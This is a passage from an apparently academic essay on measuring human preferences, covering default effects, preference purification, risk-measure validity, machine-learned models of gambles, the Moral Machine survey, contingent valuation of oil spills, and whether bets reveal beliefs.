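Under the opt-in rule, 40 percent enrol. They are going against the default, so by the last assumption they would also enrol under the opt-out rule. Under the opt-out rule, 20 percent leave the plan, and they would stay out under the opt-in rule too. So 40 percent always enrol, 20 percent never do, and the remaining 40 percent follow the default. Among the 60 percent who choose consistently, two thirds prefer enrolling. The employer has learned this without seeing anybody choose twice or knowing which of the people now in the plan are the consistent ones.

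The two-thirds figure leaves out the employees who follow the default. If none of them prefer enrolling, 40 percent of the whole workforce prefers it, and if all of them do, 80 percent does. As with the town's poll about a levy, the range stays the same whether the firm has 600 employees or 600,000. Someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preference worth counting can use the two-thirds figure. But the default determines whether these employees enrol, so the employer may care about them most.

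Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 20 and 100 percent, since we know only that at least 20 percent of employees enrol under both rules (40 and 80 add up to 20 more than 100). Goldin and Reck also point out that most people can choose an option in every frame even when most prefer the alternative. Suppose 20 percent of employees always enrol, 40 percent enrol only if they must opt in, and 40 percent enrol only if they must opt out. Enrolment will be 60 percent under either rule, even if the 80 percent whose choice depends on the rule would all rather stay out. It's hard to see why so many people would go against whatever the default is, but enrolment totals alone don't rule it out.

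### From 37 points to one number

Goldin and Reck apply their method to the insurance company that Madrian and Shea studied, which switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in 1998. Participation was 49.1 percent under the old rule and 85.9 percent under the new one. So 49.1 percent of employees always enrol, 14.1 percent never do, and 36.8 percent follow the default. Of the consistent 63.2 percent, 77.7 percent prefer enrolling. What we can conclude about everyone depends on what else we assume:

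| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer enrolling |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35.0 to 100 percent |
| All four | 49.1 to 85.9 percent |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as keen on enrolling as default-followers | 49.1 to 77.7 percent |
| All four, and default-followers are as keen as consistent employees | 77.7 percent |
| All four, and default-followers are as keen as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | About 75 percent |
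| All four, and people resist the default only when enough is at stake to justify the effort | About 69 percent |

With all four assumptions, the range is 37 points wide. The standard error from sampling is less than one point at each end, so data from a larger firm would hardly narrow the range. Each of the last three rows gives a single number, which requires an assumption about how default-followers compare with everyone else.

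Data can support or undermine some of these assumptions. Goldin and Reck find that in groups where more employees choose consistently, such as the better paid, a larger share of those consistent choosers prefer enrolling. This suggests that default-followers are less keen on the plan than consistent choosers are, which favours the third row over the fourth. The evidence is indirect, because a pattern across groups may not hold within each group. The first assumption would be undermined if employees took the default as advice. Goldin and Reck reply that employees hired under the old rule should then have moved their contributions towards the new default rate, and they didn't.

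The assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences is harder to check. In the groups of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent choosers appear to prefer staying out. They may focus too much on the present under either rule, which would make both choices mistaken in the same way. Or they may expect to leave before they have worked the two years it takes to keep the employer's contributions. Goldin and Reck find that employees in groups with less interest in enrolling tended to leave sooner, which fits the second explanation. But people who change jobs often might also be more impatient, so this evidence doesn't rule out the first.

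A better experiment could shrink the range. The employer might give some employees a simpler form, which should make the default easier to resist without changing how much anyone wants a pension. Suppose 45 percent enrol under opt-in and 70 percent under opt-out with the simple form. Consistent choosers then make up 45 + 30 = 75 percent of the workforce, instead of 60. Of the 15 percent who have become consistent, 5 enrol and 10 stay out, so only a third of them prefer enrolling, and the range for everyone is 45 to 70 percent. If a form were so simple that nobody followed the default, Goldin and Reck's assumptions would give a single figure. The employer would still have to assume that people already had these preferences, when they may have developed them only while using the simpler form.

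### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Many behavioural economists try to infer what people who follow defaults would choose if they reasoned well. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", describe bad decisions as ones people would not make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. To help people by their own standards, a planner would then work out what they would choose under those conditions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification and argue that it rests on a false account of how the mind works.

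When two energy companies sell exactly the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, it's reasonable to say that she made a mistake. It's harder to identify the mistake in an experiment where students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, since students in both groups end up with either a mug or money, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

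A purifier has to assume that the right price exists somewhere in the person's mind. Infante and colleagues say that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts the agent's choices, and the planner tries to see through it. They repeat Kahneman's objection to Plott, that economists use psychology to explain only the mistakes. They also argue against identifying the rational agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Slow thinking, they say, evolved later and seems mainly to assist the automatic kind, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

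To show that framing might still affect choices after error is removed, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, but with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better for him, he may still feel drawn to whichever is in front, and they can find no principle of reasoning that he would violate by taking it.

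But if the facts do determine an answer, a purifier can find it. The argument shows that error-free choice could depend on the display, but not how often it would. We could investigate this by telling customers about the food, giving them time to think, and seeing whether the display still affects their choices. If nearly everyone settles on fruit in both displays, the purifier has a good case for calling the cake a mistake. If customers still take whatever is in front, the purifier would have to say that they are still reasoning badly, and would need independent evidence of that.

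### A ranking that people ought to have

Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that defenders of purification can do without the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. A purified preference can then be one that Joe ought to have, given his other attitudes, even if it isn't already in his mind.

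Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that this is a more plausible way to understand purification, but thinks it fails for a different reason. Even if rationality requires people to have a complete and consistent ranking, it doesn't follow that it requires one particular ranking. A person's desires may be vague, or she may have no settled view of how to weigh one against another, and then several rankings will fit her desires equally well.

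The Allais paradox shows the difficulty. In one version, people make two choices. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage did too, although this violated his own theory of rational choice. He then imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that in each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. Only the other 11 mattered, and they offered the same options in both choices, $500,000 for certain or 10 chances in 11 of $2,500,000. He decided he preferred the certain money, changed his second answer, and felt he had corrected an error.

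But he could have become consistent by changing his first answer instead, since his theory required only that he change one of the two. Savage consulted his own taste, and his verdict is good evidence of what he was willing to settle on. It is weaker evidence that he had preferred it all along, or that someone else who first gave the same two answers would settle the same way.

Thoma worries that economists will fill such gaps with their own values. Discussions of nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods for correcting choices between gambles push people towards neutrality about risk. There may be good reasons for either, but Thoma argues that an economist who relies on them is no longer just deferring to people's own attitudes. We could ask people to settle their own rankings, but that would make purification unnecessary and would be impractical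 for large populations.

### Telling indifference from a missing ranking

An economist might reply that people who can't decide between two options are indifferent. Someone who is indifferent still has a ranking, in which the options are equal, and the planner could then pick either without doing harm. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish indifference from having no ranking.

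Suppose a woman can't choose between a small flat near the woods and a larger flat near her office, at the same rent. The rent on the larger flat then drops by $10 a month, which she certainly prefers to the original rent. If she was indifferent between the original two, she should now prefer the discounted flat to the one near the woods, because it is better than a flat she valued equally. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. Thoma makes a similar point with a building that has flats of many sizes. The largest is clearly better than the flat near the woods, but a complete ranking would require an exact size at which the flats become better, and her desires may not determine one.

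The test works only if the improvement is large enough for her to notice and care about. Even then, she may feel torn because the decision is hard and she hasn't yet discovered her ranking. If we make her choose, she will name a flat, so an ordinary record of choices won't show that a ranking is missing. To run the test, we have to let people do something other than choose.

In an experiment Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl published in 2019, participants chose repeatedly between a bet with known odds, which varied from choice to choice, and a bet with unknown odds. They could also leave the decision to a random device. Someone with a complete ranking might be indifferent at one level of the known odds, but should prefer the known bet at any better odds and the unknown bet at any worse ones, so she has a reason to accept a random decision at most once. Many participants accepted it at several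 different odds, as we would expect if they had no ranking within some range. But some people may prefer to randomise, for instance as a hedge against the unknown odds, and repeated choices of the random device don't by themselves rule that out.

Missing rankings might also help explain the mug prices. If a student has no ranking between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7, and tends to keep what she has when in doubt, she will ask for about $7 to give up the mug. The usual explanation, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, also predicts a high selling price, so we would need something like the small-improvement test to distinguish the two explanations.

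### Acting without a ranking

A doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risk contradict each other. Infante and colleagues accept that the doctor could adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. They call this adjustment regularisation, and compare it to an unemployment study in which researchers must assign one home address to each person, including people who have two or none. The choice between two homes is partly arbitrary.

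Sugden would rather give up the aim of satisfying preferences. His opportunity criterion values people's opportunities to choose, roughly on the principle that having more options is good for them, whatever they would pick. Infante and colleagues connect this with a different view of whom economists advise. If economists advise a benevolent planner, inconsistent choices are a problem because the planner doesn't know what to aim at. If they advise citizens, with officials as the citizens' agents, the citizens may know that their choices vary with context and still want officials to respect those choices.

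This approach needs much less information about people's minds. An employer who abolishes the pension plan removes an opportunity, and an employer who adds a cheap fund provides one, whether or not anyone has a stable preference for it. But the approach helps little in choosing between opt-in and opt-out, because both rules leave the same two options open to anyone willing to fill in a form. The employer could set no default and require everyone to tick a box, but that is another frame, and it may produce a third enrolment figure, as the 30-day deadline did.

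## Have larger studies brought the measures into agreement?

Many of the experiments that cast doubt on people's preferences involved a few hundred students and compared only two ways of asking. If the answers conflicted because the samples were small or the questions careless, larger, more careful studies should bring them closer together. Researchers have run such studies on several kinds of preference, with mixed results.

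### Is there one appetite for risk?

A bank might ask a new customer to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. An economist might have her choose between lotteries for real money, and a health researcher might ask how many cigarettes she smoked last week. Each could call the result a measure of her risk preference. Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether risk preference is a single trait that affects every part of life or just a name for several loosely related tendencies.

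Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same supposed trait agree. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 1 when two measures match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, cite a rule of thumb that measures of the same trait should correlate at 0.5 or above. They also describe an earlier study of eight behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires, in which the tasks correlated with each other at less than 0.10 and with the questionnaires at less than 0.06.

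Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve, someone above average on one measure has about a 55 percent chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50 percent if the measures were unrelated. Questions about attitudes to risk correlated most strongly with each other, averaging 0.41. The average was 0.21 among reports of how often people do risky things, such as drinking, and 0.20 among behavioural tasks. Measures from different categories correlated at about 0.1 or less.

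A measure is reliable to the extent that differences in people's scores don't come from random error. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about attitudes and 0.60 for reports of habits, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, which economists have relied on most. A test that gives the same person a different score each time can't agree closely with anything, yet Bagaïni and colleagues found that unreliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, explained 11.2 percent, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5 percent.

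These percentages are about why some pairs agree better than others, so noise could still be lowering all the correlations at once. A standard correction, which Zhu, Shou and Smithson describe, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Applied to the averages, it gives roughly these results:

| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise |
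|---|---|---|
| Two questions about attitudes | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two reports of habits | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| An attitude question and a behavioural task | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| An attitude question and a report of a habit | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The corrected figures are rough because they combine averages from many different surveys, and the figure for agreement between tasks is especially uncertain. They suggest that noise could account for much of the disagreement between tasks. But it can't account for the disagreement between tasks and self-reports, because their agreement would remain well below the 0.5 threshold even if every measure were perfectly reliable.

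More data about each person would therefore help a little. If researchers gave everyone the same task twelve times and averaged the scores, reliability should rise from 0.25 to 0.80, according to the usual formula. The task's correlation with an attitude question would then rise from 0.10 to about 0.18. Testing another half a million people once each would make the estimate of 0.10 more precise but wouldn't raise it.

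Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several other reasons why the measures disagree. A man without a car can't drive dangerously, however much he likes risk. A heavy smoker may be addicted, and someone who picks an odd lottery may be bad at arithmetic. Researchers can investigate these explanations by collecting data on car ownership, addiction and numeracy. Such data might reveal a common underlying trait, but so far the evidence counts heavily against treating the measures as interchangeable. A bank that replaced its questionnaire with a lottery task would put many customers in a different risk category.

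The disagreement about which measure captures a person's real risk preference is harder to settle. Bagaïni and colleagues recommend testing how well each measure predicts outcomes such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests. If one measure predicted all of them best, we would have good reason to think it captures real risk preference. If instead lottery tasks predicted portfolios best and health questions predicted hospital visits best, we would know which measure to use for each purpose, but we would not have found a single preference behind them.

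### Thirteen thousand pairs of gambles

Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about which formula describes how people choose between gambles. Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability and adds up the results. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory combines an account of gains and losses with the idea that people give small probabilities too much weight. Influential papers tested such theories on a few dozen pairs of gambles, and the largest dataset had fewer than 300 pairs, so several formulas could fit the data about equally well.

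*Choices13k* is a much larger dataset, collected from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports 242,879 judgements on 13,006 pairs of gambles. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed 9,831 of the pairs. Instead of testing only formulas that theorists had written down, they trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to find the best formula of each general kind. They then checked how often it predicted which gamble most people would choose:

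| Kind of theory | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the best utility curve | 81.4 percent |
| Prospect theory, with the best curves for prizes and probabilities | 82.3 percent |
| A mixture of two utility curves and two probability curves, depending on the gambles | 84.2 percent |
| No restrictions | 84.8 percent |

The extra data changed the outcome of one dispute. When Peterson and colleagues used only as many problems as earlier studies had, cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, did better than the original. With more problems, the original did slightly better. They also found that accuracy improved most when they let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer.

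People might still have a fixed ranking of gambles, with a single number for how much they want each one. Their choices suggest that a gamble is worth one amount beside a safe payment and another beside a long shot, but the main data record only what share of people chose each gamble. A group can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent, as in Guala's example of a hiring committee. Peterson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by fitting the mixture model to individuals, and it predicted their choices slightly better than prospect theory did. The other gamble might also affect how many mistakes people make rather than what they value. For instance, people should make fewer mistakes when one gamble is better in every respect, because the choice is easy.

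Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether the patterns held outside the online dataset. They trained a neural network on laboratory choices by Israeli students to predict what share of people would pick each gamble. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and 17 points on the online ones. A network trained on the online choices had an error of about 11 points on new online problems and 14 points on the laboratory ones. If people had behaved the same way in both settings, the network trained on the larger online dataset should have worked well in both.

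The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. One such pair looks like this:

| Prize | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| $14 | 5 percent | none |
| $90 | none | 5 percent |
| $96 | 90 percent | 85 percent |

Gamble A gives you at least as good a chance as the other gamble of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. The share of people who chose the better gamble in such pairs was nearly always between 84 and 100 percent in the laboratory, and usually between 62 and 97 percent online.

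Thomas and colleagues suspected that online workers were simply choosing less carefully than the students. They took the network trained on laboratory choices and assumed that 27.6 percent of the online workers guessed, while the rest chose as the students did but with more random error. Under this model, if 95 percent of students would pick the better gamble, about 86 percent of the non-guessing workers would too. Half of the guessers would pick it by luck, so the total for all workers would be about 76 percent. With this adjustment, the typical error on the online problems fell from about 17 points to 12, which closed more than half of the gap between the networks.

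For pairs like the one above, it's reasonable to call the worse choice a mistake, since hardly anyone wants a smaller chance of winning the same money. But the adjustment applies to all the gambles, including those where neither choice is obviously wrong. The online participants were also American workers rather than Israeli students, and they had fewer rounds of practice, so some of the difference may reflect different tastes or less experience. We also can't assume that the laboratory data are the correct ones, because Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants often ignore instructions too, and that Mechanical Turk workers did better than them on one test of attention.

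Later studies suggest that the choice of gambles matters as much as their number. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, predicted the sure payment that people would accept in place of a lottery. When they trained and tested models on the same group of people, flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed economic theories in most groups. When they tested the models on a new group, one of the flexible methods could have an error more than six times the best achievable, while the error of cumulative prospect theory rarely exceeded 2.6 times the best. Cumulative prospect theory lost this advantage when all the groups faced the same lotteries, apparently because the flexible methods had trouble with unfamiliar lotteries rather than unfamiliar people.

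*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) compares collections of gambles and similarly finds that the results depend on which gambles each collection contains. The designers of one collection picked problems that would produce well-known anomalies, including the Allais paradox, which makes it easier to detect the mental shortcuts that might cause them. An earlier collection with fewer such problems shows a narrower range of behaviour. Peterson and colleagues likewise found that people exaggerated small probabilities much less than in classic studies, and thought this was partly because the problems in their own study were more varied. Two researchers could therefore disagree about how strongly people distort probabilities because they studied different gambles, even if each is right about their own set.

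A new search through the same data hasn't improved the predictions much. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that tries formulas and keeps those that balance accuracy against simplicity. It rediscovered both expected utility theory and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory reached 82.4 percent accuracy on *choices13k*, almost the same as in 2021.

Different kinds of data may do more to separate mistakes from tastes. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games in which each player's winnings depend on what the other does. A model with a fixed amount of random error achieved 82 percent of an unrestricted neural network's improvement over random guessing. This rose to 96 percent when the amount of error, and how much error players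 expected from their opponents, could vary from game to game. A second experiment tested whether the model was picking up difficulty. People took longer to choose and said they were less certain in games that the researchers' index rated as more complex. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24, but they are evidence from outside the choices themselves that some of the variation is confusion.

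### Whom should the car spare?

In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine to find out what the public wanted self-driving cars to do in unavoidable accidents. Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, killing one group or the other. The groups differed in size and in characteristics such as age, sex and social status. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018 as *The Moral Machine Experiment*, which covered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

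Visitors strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger people than older people, with a standard error of less than a tenth of a point. Many visitors were young, educated men, so they weren't a random sample of humanity, but the sample was large enough to compare different kinds of people and different countries. For example, the preference for saving the young was noticeably weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and China.

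The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the website had made visitors favour one group over the other. In their own studies, when they added the option of treating both groups equally, people overwhelmingly wanted self-driving cars to ignore age, sex and social status.

Both results can be accurate. A gap of 49 points means that, when age was at issue, visitors saved the young roughly 75 percent of the time and the old 25 percent. Suppose that visitors who wanted equal treatment picked at random when they had to choose, while everyone else saved the young. Half of the first group would then have saved the old, so that group could have included at most about half of all visitors. If the visitors had the same views as Bigman and Gray's participants, the share who wanted equal treatment was much higher, and many of those who wanted it must have tended to save the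 young when they couldn't choose equality. These views are consistent, since someone may think a car should ignore age, yet save a child if forced to pick.

A small change in the question revealed this support for equal treatment. Another 40 million decisions on the original website would not have, because visitors could not express it there. A defender of the website might reply that the equal option attracts people who want to avoid a hard decision or appear fair. Researchers could test this by telling participants what equal treatment would involve, such as a car that ignores age and so kills a child in half of these accidents, and asking whether they still want it.

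Even if we knew how everyone would answer every version, carmakers and governments would still have to decide which answers to use. One practical argument for the equal option is that a manufacturer can build a car that doesn't distinguish people by age. A German government commission had already concluded in 2017 that cars must not make such distinctions, and it didn't treat this as a question for a vote. Someone who agrees with the commission could accept all the Moral Machine's figures as a description of public opinion and still refuse to program a car with them.

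### What is an unspoiled coast worth?

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Fishermen could show how much income they had lost, but many other Americans cared about the coast without planning to go there. Since there was no market price for what an unspoiled coast was worth to them, economists used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something.

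For the state of Alaska, the economist Richard Carson and his colleagues interviewed about a thousand people across the United States. They described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill and asked whether people would vote for it if it raised their taxes by a given amount. The median household was willing to pay about $31. Multiplied by roughly 91 million households, this came to $2.8 billion.

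Exxon funded research by critics of the method. In one experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay for a programme to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 per household. Critics concluded that people weren't valuing the birds at all, and were perhaps naming a suitable donation to a good cause.

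Supporters of contingent valuation blamed the result on the experiment's design. The researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and told them that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 percent of the population. Someone who cares about the survival of the species might reasonably see little difference between the three programmes. A better survey could test this explanation, for instance by describing a loss that threatens the whole population.

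The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was good enough for assessing damages. In 1993 the panel recommended strict rules. Researchers should interview people in person, ask them to vote on a programme at a stated cost instead of naming an amount, and remind them what else they could do with the money. They should also show that people would pay more to prevent greater damage. The panel thought surveys that met these standards could give courts a starting point.

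Researchers went on to produce thousands of contingent valuation studies without reaching agreement. In 2012 a leading economics journal published opposing articles by Carson and the economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman). Carson argued that good surveys usually do find that people will pay more for a larger benefit, and that refusing to use them in effect gives many natural resources a value of zero. In an article subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless", Jerry Hausman argued that people promise more in surveys than they would actually pay, demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and still give answers that don't vary properly with the size of the benefit. He thought most respondents have no settled preference about such things and invent one during the interview.

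The dispute about size is partly over what a survey has to show. Suppose one group would pay $30 to clean up a lake, and another would pay $35 to clean up that lake and a second one. The survey passes the basic test because people would pay more for more. Hausman favours a stricter test, in which researchers tell a third group that the first lake is already being cleaned at their expense and ask what they would add for the second. If they say $5, the answers are consistent, apart from small effects of having less money left. If they say $25, people would pay $55 for the two lakes separately but only $35 for both together. Researchers can run this test without knowing what a clean lake is really worth, so better data could expose a problem, but the test can't tell us whether $35 or $55 is right.

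The 2010 explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig caused an even larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico and led to another major survey. Richard Bishop and colleagues, who worked on it for the US government and published the results in 2017, told some people about a smaller set of injuries: oiled marshes, dead birds and lost trips to the coast. They told others about a larger set that also included harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and young turtles, among other things. Households would pay an average of $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger. Multiplying $153 by about 113 million households gives an estimate of $17.2 billion.

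This study was far more careful than the one about birds, and people did pay more to prevent greater harm, though a critic can point out that they paid only $17 more for a long list of extra injuries. In the same year, Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train edited a volume of criticism of contingent valuation, containing research funded by BP, the company responsible for the well. One of its arguments is that surveys should have to pass the stricter test. Both sides have had paying clients, so it's sensible to look at the studies themselves rather than at who concluded what. The studies show that better surveys can remove some of the early failures, but not that people valued preventing the extra injuries at $17. The small difference might reflect either a modest concern for dolphins and corals or a general willingness to spend around $150 on a disaster.

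An experiment in which some people had to pay could measure how much others exaggerate what they would pay. But a court would still have to decide whether to count a payment that someone makes mainly to feel she has helped. Some economists would exclude it because the feeling depends on giving, not on the state of the coast. Others would count it because she is still willing to give up the money.

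### Where people's answers do fit together

Researchers get much more consistent answers about some subjects. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 3,510 American professors where they would most like to publish. Universities often judge academics by the journals they publish in, but it was unclear how much the members of a field agree about which journals are best. Each professor listed journals and conferences and then compared them two at a time, making about 46 comparisons on average and 163,002 in total across all professors.

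The researchers calculated a ranking of journals for each professor, and only 3.3 percent of the professors' comparisons contradicted their rankings. That is an average of one or two per professor, and more than half had none. The figure slightly understates the inconsistency, because the researchers fitted each ranking to the same answers they were checking. But the survey concentrated on journals that a professor seemed to rank close together, which are the hardest to compare. Most inconsistencies involved journals near the bottom of people's lists.

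When two professors rank journals differently, the disagreement is probably real and not the result of careless answers, because each professor's own answers are mostly consistent. Disagreements are also much larger in some fields than in others. A ranking based on everyone else in the field correctly predicted 79.2 percent of an economist's comparisons but only 66.5 percent of a computer scientist's.

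The study also tested impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive, which many universities use to judge journals. Professors preferred the journal with the higher impact factor in just 64 percent of comparisons, while their field's ranking predicted 71 percent of the same comparisons. So people who disagree about whether impact factors reflect what academics want can get a fairly clear answer from these data.

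Only about 6 percent of the invited professors started the survey, and those who did may care more than usual about journals. Their consistency is also between answers to the same kind of question in a single session, which is a much easier test than agreement between a questionnaire and a lottery. As a second measure, the survey began by asking professors to name the journal they would most like to publish in. On average, these journals were noticeably lower in the field's ranking than the ones that came top in the professors' own comparisons. Even professors who hardly ever contradict themselves can therefore give different answers to two questions about what they want most.

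Van Buskirk and colleagues looked at where the professors had published, but didn't observe where they had submitted papers. The professors had published in about one more of their own five favourite journals than of their field's five favourites. This suggests that their answers are connected with their behaviour, though they may have come to like the journals that accepted their papers. The survey software also suggested journals from each professor's publication record as they made their lists, which could by itself have produced some of the difference.

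The professors' answers were probably so consistent because they had spent years forming opinions of these journals by reading them, submitting papers to them and hearing colleagues praise or dismiss them. They also chose which journals to compare and never had to put a dollar value on a preference. People asked about oil spills and runaway cars usually have none of these advantages and are more likely to form their preferences while answering.

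We can't tell from this study which of the advantages matters most, but researchers could easily test this. They could ask the same professors to compare journals from a field they know only slightly, or to say how much salary they would give up to publish in each of their favourites. If the professors' answers were consistent for unfamiliar journals but conflicted once money was involved, then translating preferences into dollars would be causing more of the inconsistency than a lack of experience.

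## Can data separate what people value from what they believe?

Two professors who rank journals differently may want different things from a journal, or they may both want a promotion and disagree about which journal will help them get it. Similarly, one voter might oppose a new tax on the rich because she dislikes redistribution, while another would welcome more equality but opposes the tax because he expects it to destroy jobs. A pollster who asks only whether they support the tax will get the same answer from both.

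Guala's example of two diners who picked the same restaurant despite opposite preferences raised the same problem. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives a more dramatic example, in which a man who does not want a new government may still join a riot against the current one because he thinks it is dangerous to stay out.

### Two voters with the same worry

Expected utility theory multiplies utility by probability, so voters with different values and beliefs can give the same danger equal weight. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a proposed tax will destroy many jobs, and rates that outcome at 50 units of harm. Paul thinks the chance is 50 percent but rates the harm at only 20. Since 0.2 × 50 and 0.5 × 20 both equal 10, each expects 10 units of harm. If each also expects the tax to bring 4 units of benefit, both will vote against it.

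Now suppose a study convinces both of them that the chance of job losses is only 10 percent. Maria's worry falls to 5 units, which still outweighs the benefit, but Paul's falls to 2 and he changes sides. So anyone who wants to persuade these voters, or predict how they will react to news, needs to know more than how they vote now. Their reactions to the study would help tell them apart, but only if we knew that both had believed it. If we knew only that Maria's vote stayed the same, we couldn't tell whether she minds job losses a great deal or thinks the study is wrong.

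### Why not offer them a bet?

We could try to measure Maria's belief by offering her a ticket that pays $100 if the jobs disappear. If she will pay up to $20 for it, she presumably thinks the chance is 20 percent. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices among bets satisfy certain postulates, we can represent those choices with a utility for each outcome and exactly one set of probabilities.

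This method assumes that $100 is worth the same to Maria whether or not the jobs disappear. If her own job is at risk, money might be worth twice as much to her when the jobs are gone. She would then pay up to about $33 for the ticket, even though she still thinks the chance of the jobs disappearing is 20 percent. Decision theorists call this problem state-dependent utility, where a state is one way the world might turn out.

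*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If she would value it three times as much, her indifference implies that she puts his chance of recovery at 75 percent, and if nine times as much, at 50 percent.

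Observing more of a person's bets wouldn't settle which probabilities and utilities are hers. We can replace her probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and then multiply her utility in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. Probability times utility stays the same in every state, so the old and new versions predict the same choices. Tsakas points out that even knowing all her preferences over bets wouldn't be enough to identify her beliefs.

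### What choices can test

Savage avoided the ambiguity by assuming that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which a person receives it. Choices can sometimes show that this is false. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose he would become more cautious about money if she died, so that the utility of a sum is the sum itself if she lives but only its square root if she dies.

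We offer him a $100 prize and let him bet either on her death or on an event with a 10 percent chance, such as her recovering quickly enough to go home the next day. He bets on the quick recovery, because its expected value to him is 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 0.5 × √100 = 5 for her death. If the prize is $9, he bets on her death, because the values are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. This switch violates one of Savage's postulates, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on. An observer who tried both prizes would therefore see that his choices don't fit Savage's theory.

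Suppose instead that Mr. Smith would enjoy everything half as much without his wife. His choices then satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and an observer who uses Savage's method will conclude that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die. No further bet could correct this, because a man who really held that belief, and valued money equally in both cases, would make the same choices. (If Mr. Smith would stop caring about money without her, he would never bet on her death, and the observer would conclude that he thinks it impossible.) So choices can refute the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state, but they can't confirm it.

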